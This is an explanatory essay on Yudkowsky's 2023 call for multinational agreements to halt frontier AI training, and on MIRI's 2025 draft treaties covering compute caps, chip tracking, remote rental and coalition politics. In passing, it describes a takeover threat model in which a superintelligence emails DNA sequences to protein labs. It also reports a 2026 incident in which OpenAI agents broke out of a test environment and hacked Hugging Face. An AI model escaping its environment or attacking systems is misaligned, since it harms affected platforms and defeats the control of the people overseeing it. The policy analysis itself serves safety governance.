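# Yudkowsky's call for multinational agreements to stop banned AI training moving abroad

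## What the 2023 essay asked for and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American decision theorist, wrote in a TIME magazine essay published on 29 March 2023, "Make immediate multinational agreements to prevent the prohibited activities from moving elsewhere." The prohibited activities are the large computations that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop them worldwide and indefinitely because he expected an AI smarter than humans to kill everyone on Earth. He called for agreements between countries because a company banned from doing something in one country can often do it in another.

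Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. According to TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked on aligning AI since 2001, and many people regard him as a founder of the field. Aligning AI means getting a powerful system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter, whose signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked them to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the letter, but Yudkowsky declined because he thought six months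 was better than nothing but far too little for the danger he saw.

The letter contains no provision against training moving abroad, and a six-month pause hardly needed one. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and covered all key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories failed to act quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that very few developers could train such systems anyway. A company would also gain little by setting up abroad to escape a rule that might lapse before the new site opened. Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite ban. The longer a ban lasts, the more a company gains by moving and the more time a rival has to build, so he had to address a problem that the letter could leave out.

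### Why the halt had to be worldwide

The letter was about AI that competes with humans at general tasks. Yudkowsky was concerned with the next stage, superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers make a modern AI by running a process that adjusts an enormous array of numbers until the results improve, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system will aim at. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence made this way would most likely not care about humans at all, and would use the matter they are made of for something else. He did not claim the problem was unsolvable, but he wrote that survival would take precision, preparation and new science, and probably a different kind of system. He saw nobody with a plan for getting there. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, by his account, had no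 plan.

He then argued that nobody could correct the first failure. Engineers usually learn from what breaks, but a failure with a superintelligence would kill the people who could learn from it. In a talk the same year (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he said he would expect people to solve alignment if they had unlimited time and retries, as scientists normally assume they have. Developers also cannot approach the dangerous level and stop just short of it, because nobody can calculate where it lies, and a laboratory might cross it without noticing.

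Yudkowsky observed that the systems of 2023 came more than 60 years after AI was first proposed, and thought that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years or more. This is a guess by analogy, since the pace of one research effort is weak evidence about the pace of another. But his argument for an indefinite halt depends only on safety taking much longer than the next few generations of models, and he thought capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment.

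This reasoning applies wherever the AI is trained. Yudkowsky did not expect a superintelligence to stay inside the computers that trained it. For example, he thought it could email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make proteins to order, and so get a foothold in the physical world from anywhere with a network connection. Banning a polluting factory gives a country cleaner air even if the factory reopens abroad, but if Yudkowsky is right, a ban on AI training does not protect a country's citizens when the training moves elsewhere. In an addendum of 31 March, he wrote that "If anyone anywhere builds" such a system under present conditions, everyone dies.

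A national ban that only moved the training abroad would therefore achieve a delay at most. Yudkowsky saw some value in delay, and he accepted that the policy might start in the United States, provided China could see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. But moving chips and staff might set a developer back by a year or two, which is short compared with thirty years. If the work moved to less careful developers, the ban could leave everyone worse off.

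The essay also describes the same problem on a smaller scale, among AI researchers. Yudkowsky wrote that many of them privately fear a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue if they quit. A national law can solve this problem for the companies in one country by stopping them all at once, but each government can still reason that its own restraint changes nothing.

Much of Yudkowsky's argument for multinational agreements holds even if one doubts that extinction is nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should still agree that location makes no difference, because everyone faces that risk wherever the training happens. The lower figure changes how much they should be willing to give up to stop the training. The argument is much weaker for people who worry mainly about lost jobs or biased decisions, because those harms arise largely where people use a system, and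 national rules can reduce them. Anyone who thinks present methods cannot lead to superintelligence has no reason to want the halt. The call for agreements therefore depends on the premise that building superintelligence would most likely kill everyone, for which Yudkowsky offered reasoning and the opinion of "many researchers", himself included, but no experiment and no estimate.

### The demands, and what agreements add to each

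Yudkowsky set out most of his programme in a single paragraph, and nearly all of it concerns hardware. A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers using data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The work runs on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the purpose. Yudkowsky refers to GPUs, the most common kind. A cluster is a large number of these chips networked to work on one task.

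Large training runs need large clusters, which are the first item on Yudkowsky's list. Researchers often measure a cluster in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year of continuous use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed, that much computation would take one H100 over three centuries and a thousand of them about four months. Real clusters would take longer because they run below peak speed.

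Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters and training runs. Any government can do that on its own territory, but developers could then rent foreign clusters over the internet without moving any chips. Multinational agreements would close those clusters too.

Yudkowsky next called for a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted the cap lowered over the years because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to train a dangerous system, an unchanged cap no longer prevents that training. Countries would have to lower their caps together, because otherwise the slowest to do so would become the obvious place to train.

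Yudkowsky allowed no exemption for governments or militaries. Domestic law is weakest on this point, because a state can secretly exempt itself, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to continue its own programme. A mutual promise, with some means of checking it, gives each side a reason to stop. He did consider one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without internet text and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would have dropped it immediately if it complicated matters. It probably would, because every country would need the same definition of a biology system and a way to tell when a developer had relabelled another kind of system as one.

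After calling for agreements, Yudkowsky demanded that all GPUs sold be tracked. A national register cannot track a chip after export unless the importing country takes over the record. Last, he asked governments to be willing to use force, including an airstrike, against a data centre in a country outside the agreement. This demand presupposes that an agreement is in place. In treaty language, a state that has joined is a party and one that has not is a non-party.

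### What the sentence leaves open

Yudkowsky did not name the countries that should sign. He did not expect every country to do so, since his demand about force assumes that some would stay out, and in the March addendum he said a plan would be unworkable if it needed every country to sign voluntarily. He proposed no body to check compliance, gave no numerical threshold for "large", and described no steps between a refusal to join and the use of force. He also set no test for deciding when the halt could end.

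"Moving elsewhere" is also vague. Relocation, which means moving banned training to a place where the ban does not apply, can involve shipping the chips, researchers emigrating, or the company reincorporating abroad. The company can also stay where it is and rent foreign chips remotely. Tracking GPU sales helps with shipped chips but does little to stop researchers from emigrating. In the TED talk, Yudkowsky added monitoring all data centres to his list and spoke of an international coalition whose ban should be "actually and universally effective". He called the proposal his "best bad take" and said he did not expect it to happen.

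### The two drafts of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international agreement against building superintelligence. The book's website carries MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out such an agreement in fifteen articles. According to MIRI's introduction, its technical governance team wrote the draft after members of the US Congress asked what legislation would help. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. They call their numbers best guesses and expect that governments would spread the contents over several treaties.

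MIRI's draft agreement fills several of the essay's gaps. A new International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance. Each party would ban the dangerous work on its own territory and "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent it in non-party states. MIRI compares this with the 1970 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb, and judges such a promise too weak when a single success anywhere would be fatal. If a state refuses, the measures short of force are trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also provides for what it calls Protective Actions, which are cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes against projects to build superintelligence.

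The draft treaty also defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2026) reworks the same fifteen articles and adds a long defence of them. Its four authors, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, all work at MIRI, which first released the report in November 2025. A conference published it in its proceedings the following July. The report replaces the world agency with a coalition led by the United States and China, and gives the checking to a Coalition Technical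 Body. In MIRI's announcement, the team describes the report as an attempt to detail the agreement the book argues for, and says the halt could last decades.

Both drafts go further than the essay by restricting research as well as training. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on the book's website, attributes AI progress to better chips, longer training runs on more chips, and better algorithms. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed to address better algorithms only indirectly, by lowering the cap on training compute as they improved. The MIRI team would forbid some of the research that improves algorithms, which brings an agreement much closer to governing what individual scientists may do.

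Scher and colleagues, not Yudkowsky, wrote the report and chose its thresholds and procedures. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

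## How banned training could move abroad and how a treaty would block it

MIRI's two draft agreements define banned training by how much compute it uses. Each party would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international body, which could monitor them. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission.

A separate limit covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. The draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and treats all work on models older than the treaty as post-training. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The post-training limit would restrict how much people could improve these models, since a treaty cannot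 recall the files.

The ban starts slightly below the best models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the drafters limited computation, which inspectors can measure, and picked a cautious figure. To train above the limit, a developer has to gather enough chips and skilled people in a place where nobody enforces it.

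### Shipping chips to a non-party

Under both drafts, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, that factory would have to stop making AI chips. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

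The regulator would normally approve sales between parties but refuse sales to non-parties unless there was a strong reason for an exception (a "presumption of denial"). The drafters are stricter about chip-making equipment, even between parties, because a factory can supply a country for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. They worry that a state could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

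Tracking every AI chip looks possible because so few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and perhaps only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips need. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that those plants need to print the smallest circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Losing access to any one of these suppliers could stop production, so anyone outside the treaty would have to replace them all.

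China is the main exception, because it has an emerging chip industry and is trying to reproduce each step. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it virtually impossible for outsiders to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the coalition includes China, the United States and their close allies. That claim would be much weaker if China stayed out.

Controlling the factories does nothing about chips that have already left them. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis more recently estimated the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws about 700 watts, so if cooling and other equipment doubled that, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s.

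The MIRI team expects such stocks to dwindle, because chips wear out and become obsolete. But better algorithms can make up for lost hardware. If a country loses a third of its chips each year, but its researchers also cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, the amount it can do with its remaining chips still doubles every year. Chip ageing therefore helps the coalition only if research outside it also slows down.

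Governments can also relax their export rules. In January 2026, the United States replaced its presumption of denial for some chip sales to China with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The change covered hardware such as Nvidia's H200, subject to outside testing and other conditions. A treaty would make such a change harder by requiring other parties' agreement, but commercial pressure to sell would remain.

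### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also leave the chips where they are and use them over the internet. Inside the coalition, both drafts address this by requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this kind of access would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide.

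MIRI would let customers from non-parties keep renting chips in these facilities, though it says the coalition could cut them off. But inspectors would have no access to data centres in non-parties, so a developer could rent chips there instead. Inspectors would also find it much harder to judge what a finished model is doing than to spot training, so someone could rent supervised chips to run an existing model that helps design better training methods. MIRI wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved a great deal since then.

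Although the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese AI laboratories have used those chips remotely in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this business. The US Commerce Department's export-control office said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

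The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule works. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, which equals about 760 H100s at 15,840 units each. Linked data centres count as one, which stops operators from splitting a large contract into small pieces. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires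 licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

The rule's full effect is not yet known. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres for inference. If they do, the rule will partly have moved the training again, this time to chips already in China.

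The case supports Yudkowsky's worry in that training moved to wherever developers could get chips, without the developers emigrating. It also shows that a state with power over the chip supply can impose conditions on data centres in countries that never agreed to them. But the Chinese laboratories went abroad for better hardware, not to escape a ban on training. China permits large training runs, so the laboratories could rent openly and keep their staff at home. A company evading a halt would also have to hide the work from its own government, so the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how many companies would try.

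The US rule is also far too loose to enforce a halt. A company could stay just under the US threshold and still complete a run that both drafts ban, since 760 H100s at half their peak speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

### Large clusters, and many small ones

How quickly a cluster reaches the limit determines when inspectors have to find it. Training never uses all of a chip's peak speed, and MIRI calls 50% realistic but optimistic. At that rate an H100 performs about 4.95 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the time a run takes is

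time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 4.95 × 10¹⁴).

Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the drafts do not restrict groups of that size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s in a country outside the treaty would need about 2.3 days. MIRI's figures are half as long because MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The sixteen-chip threshold is less effective at protecting the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in under five months.

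A run of 2.3 days leaves almost no time for diplomacy. When one party complains about another, the drafts allow five days for an explanation, and the cluster could complete two such runs in that time. Crossing 10²⁴ FLOP does not mean that someone has built a superintelligence. The same cluster would need more than three weeks to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 exceeded, and about eight months to reach 10²⁶. But under the drafts' reasoning, nobody knows which run will be dangerous, so the coalition would have to find large clusters before they start training.

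Building a large data centre gives more warning than the training run itself. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and a site of that size usually has an electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres this large. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, and 100 could do so in about eight months, so clusters of a wide range of sizes could break the limit without being detected.

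Within the coalition, domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers would help fill this gap. Under MIRI's timetable, parties would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest ones would take two years. In countries outside the treaty, the coalition would have to rely on outside observation, spies and informants. If it found a cluster there and could not persuade the government to close it, it would have to decide whether to use force.

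A developer might also spread the work over many sites that each stay within the sixteen-chip limit. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and if they could work together without delays, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The drafts make this illegal by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to detect the sites, each of which would look legal by itself.

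At present, the slowness of ordinary internet connections is a better protection than the legal definition, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Researchers could overcome this with methods that need less communication, so both drafts restrict research into distributed training. The If Anyone Builds It draft also restricts research into methods suited to consumer hardware. These restrictions could slow further progress, but methods already published would remain available, and the restrictions would not apply to researchers in countries that have not joined the treaty.

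### Moving people and laboratories

Relatively few people know how to train the most capable models. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks the essential group probably numbers in the hundreds. Their small number makes it feasible to keep in touch with many of them, but also means a country outside the treaty could gain a lot by recruiting a few dozen.

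The drafts address this with a "do-not-assist" rule, which bars parties from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying tools and chips for it. MIRI gives the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Each party involved must stop its own part, regardless of what the others do. Researchers who once worked on restricted topics could be interviewed and have their employment monitored, and the book's draft adds monitoring of their whereabouts.

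According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, these obligations "travel with people and organizations", and researchers who continue the work in a country outside the treaty should know that they risk arrest. The articles are less clear, because they require each party to prevent banned research by anyone "within its jurisdiction" but do not expressly require it to prosecute citizens for what they do abroad. Parties would need national laws that cover work done abroad. The publishing ban would also face constitutional objections in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

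Some rules already follow companies across borders. The legal commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that US guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that chip licensing applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. The United States can enforce this because it has power over the sellers. It has no similar power over a researcher who has emigrated permanently, is paid by a country outside the treaty and uses chips that are already there. It could request extradition, but a government that recruited the researcher would be unlikely to agree.

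Opponents of a pause have predicted since 2023 that it would drive research into countries with weaker safety rules. They argue that the major powers are unlikely to agree on a pause, so a realistic one would cover only some countries. Laboratories in those countries could then train secretly on rented foreign hardware. The least cautious researchers would join companies elsewhere, perhaps working remotely, and governments outside the pause would invest more to get ahead. By slowing careful developers, opponents argue, the pause would leave more of the work to careless ones.

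Do-not-assist rules partly address this objection. Someone who works remotely for a foreign laboratory can still be arrested at home, and a company with customers or property in the coalition has a lot to lose. The MIRI team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent. From 1994, it gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

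The rules are weakest against people who are willing to leave permanently, and the objection is right that those are likely to be the people who take the danger least seriously. How much damage they could do depends on the hardware they could use abroad. The critics had in mind a pause by some Western countries that did not restrict chip development, whereas the drafts restrict chip sales and research and assume that China takes part. A few hundred emigrants with old chips would progress much more slowly than they would with access to a Chinese or American data centre.

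A government could also sign the agreement and secretly pay for banned work in a country that had not signed. The MIRI team lists this as a danger of partial membership, because suspicion of it alone could lead other parties to abandon their promises. If the government sent its own chips, they would go missing from the register that parties must update every 90 days. If it sent only money and advice, the evidence would have to come from intelligence services or whistleblowers. The drafts promise asylum to whistleblowers.

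Inspections would help little. Parties must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but non-parties don't have to, and parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous work in non-party countries. MIRI's report also requires every member of the governing council to consent to an inspection. Since the United States and China would be the only initial members, each could block an inspection of itself. The book's draft avoids this by requiring only a majority of a 15-member council. MIRI's report relies on the United States and China to watch each other independently through their intelligence services.

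### Why the cap has to fall

Yudkowsky wanted the cap lowered as algorithms improved, and the same reasoning applies to every limit in the drafts. MIRI uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach the same level falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap that held ability constant would have to follow

cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ.

After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate.

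| Years after the start | Cap that holds ability constant (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Number of H100s that would need four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | 0.2 |

By the fourth year, a fifth of one H100 could do what had taken sixteen at the start, and inspectors would have to consider ordinary consumer computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try. This is its main reason for wanting to ban research that makes training more efficient. If the research ban worked perfectly, the cap could stay the same.

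The threefold rate is an average over past years, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were twofold, the cap after four years would be 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. If it were tenfold, the cap would be 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in three and a half hours. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After a similar discovery, the cap would need to drop at once from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

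Research in a country outside the treaty could also make the existing cap too high. If a laboratory there publishes a more efficient training method, developers everywhere can read about it, and a run that was harmless under the cap may no longer be. The parties would then have to lower the cap at home because of research they had banned. If the laboratory kept its method secret, the parties' own developers couldn't use it, but the coalition would have to search for smaller clusters abroad and might not know that it needed to.

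MIRI's report offers a partial defence by letting monitored runs use only techniques on an approved list, which would keep new foreign methods out of them. Runs below 10²² FLOP would have no such restriction, and after four years of threefold annual progress abroad, a run of roughly that size could match one the parties had banned at the start. This limit would therefore have to come down too, which would increasingly restrict universities and small companies. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but after that the United States or China could veto the change.

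Critics of a pause conclude that progress abroad limits how long it can last. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that foreign research could, in the extreme, cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this to take many years for a state with few chips. That expectation is reasonable for a small country with ageing chips, but much less so for one with a large research community and its own chip factories.

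## Which governments would have to join, and why they might not

If most countries stopped training large AI systems, any country that carried on would soon have better AI than the rest, and its companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for inspections. It would also benefit from any safety gained because the others stopped. Economists call this free riding, and it gives every government a reason to keep training while others stop.

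The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how refusal to join could spread from one country to others. A company close to superintelligence would make enormous profits if it succeeded and would never have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone, so it would lobby its government to stay out. More careful companies elsewhere would then lobby against joining because they would have to compete with it. Members also have to spend money monitoring countries that stay out, even harmless ones. This burden is greatest at the beginning, when a few members are watching many outsiders, and for small countries with little intelligence capacity.

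A government may also want to stop but fear that a rival will overtake it. Suppose it believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p*, and it values success at *B* and the loss of everyone at *L*. If nobody else is building, it gains by going ahead only when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

If building superintelligence carries a 1% chance of extinction, it is worthwhile only if the benefit of success is more than 1/99 of the loss from extinction. At 10%, the benefit has to be more than a ninth of the loss, and at 90%, more than nine times the loss. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky would therefore not want to build, even if it had no rivals. But if a rival is certain to build anyway, a government that stops gives up *B* and barely reduces the risk. Two governments that both fear superintelligence could keep building for this reason, and an agreement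 with inspections would let both stop. It would do much less to restrain a government that thinks the danger is tiny, because that government would still rather build.

### How long a partial halt would last

MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to match the models the leaders had when they stopped. MIRI says it is unclear how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

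The six-month figure still looks about right. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, though American companies also had stronger models that they had not released. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could slow down without waiting for China. The argument has some merit. A developer that is behind can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, but it would lose that help once it drew level, so Chinese companies could take much longer to pass the Americans than to catch up with them.

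That would make a short American slowdown safer than the six-month figure suggests, but Yudkowsky wanted a halt that might last thirty years, far longer than even a two-year lead would cover. The estimate for a US–China pause is harder to check, because developers in other countries now buy American chips and build on models from the two leaders. Without those chips and models they would progress more slowly, unless researchers left the United States and China to join them.

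### Building the coalition

MIRI would start with the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. Places that control the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would also have to join early, as would countries that already own large numbers of AI chips. MIRI expects nearly all other countries to follow, since most depend on trade with the United States or China. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so the two founding countries would need another way to put TSMC's factories there under inspection.

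Most countries would give up very little by joining, because nobody there trains anything near the limit. The few that have large clusters, or the money to buy them, would be the most tempted to stay out.

The two drafts differ in who would run the agreement. The If Anyone Builds It draft has an executive council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have permanent seats, and all the parties elect the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. MIRI's later report has a council of two, the United States and China, which must agree on everything. They could choose to admit other states with significant power or influence over AI.

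It would be hard to persuade governments to accept either design. Under the book's draft, a majority could lower the training limits against the wishes of the United States and China, which have the most to lose. Russia would have a permanent seat because of its standing in 1945, while the Netherlands would have to win an election. The two-member council is more likely to attract the countries that matter most, and it can act faster, but every other country would have to obey limits set by two rivals.

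To make joining worthwhile, the MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help, and the founders would pay for most of the early monitoring. States that stayed out would be unable to buy chips and would face import bans on their AI services. These incentives would probably appeal to a country with no AI industry of its own. They are less likely to persuade one with a serious chance of building the world's most powerful AI, since the coalition can offer it only the kinds of AI the treaty still allows.

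Import bans also depend on which countries stay out. Members could easily do without a small country's AI services, but if the United States or China stayed out, a ban would cut members off from many of the best models, and their own companies and voters would object.

Under the book's draft treaty, a party could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to spend that year handing over its large clusters and chip-making equipment to the international agency's control, or permanently disabling them. This is much stricter than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and doesn't make a departing country give up or disable its equipment. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

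The strict terms guard against a similar departure, but they also make joining a bigger commitment, because a government that signs promises to give up its most valuable computers if it later leaves. The other members could probably hold a small country to that promise, but it is hard to see who would hold the United States or China to it.

### Disbelief, distrust and state power

Many people doubt that governments will ever take the danger seriously enough to sign. MIRI accepts that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, but argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough reason to. It adds that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could produce it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says some countries might deny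 the danger even after most had accepted it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want strict enforcement.

Part of this prediction has already been tested. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI that September. The near miss got governments' attention within weeks, but they responded with meetings and proposals for better testing.

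Distrust is a problem even among governments that believe in the danger. MIRI expects China and the United States to each assume the other is hiding chips, so it rejects voluntary declarations and wants inspectors to track down existing chips. Inspectors of the kind AI Frontiers describes would make cheating difficult at sites they knew about, but governments would mostly suspect cheating at sites the inspectors hadn't found.

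MIRI thinks that large secret government clusters probably do not exist yet but may appear as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean for their power. If so, inspectors would have much less to search for under an early agreement. MIRI also admits that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves. Inspections can make leaders less likely to face that choice, but inspectors cannot prove that no hidden cluster exists.

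Critics have also argued since 2023 that an indefinite worldwide halt would need oppressive powers, and perhaps a world government. They point to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting other countries, even though governments broadly agree that they would collect more tax if none did. A country that broke the halt to develop advanced AI could profit far more.

The critics expect that enforcing a halt would require greater government powers over time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times more expensive, normal progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. By one estimate based on the human brain, training a human-level AI should eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both drafts. Once that much computation is cheap, a government could enforce the halt only by monitoring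 ordinary people's computers and suppressing research papers. The critics fear that such a regime would damage a society long after the halt ended. They accept that even a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but they do not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough.

MIRI concedes that a government could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. It suggests narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards, and notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. It mainly argues that the alternative is worse, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give between one and ten people unrivalled power.

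That comparison is relevant only if someone can build a superintelligence that obeys, which MIRI thinks unlikely with present methods. The research bans are a better answer to the critics because, if they worked, nobody would have to monitor home computers, and the restrictions would fall mainly on the thousands or tens of thousands of people who MIRI believes have the necessary skills. But those people would lose some freedom to publish and to choose their work, possibly for decades. If the bans didn't fully work, governments would still face the choice the critics describe.

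### Whether governments could act immediately

Yudkowsky asked for "immediate" agreements, and governments rarely work that fast. They began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014. Those talks run by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Twelve years later, in September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still asking for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). If an AI treaty took as long, both of MIRI's estimated leads would run out many years before it was ready.

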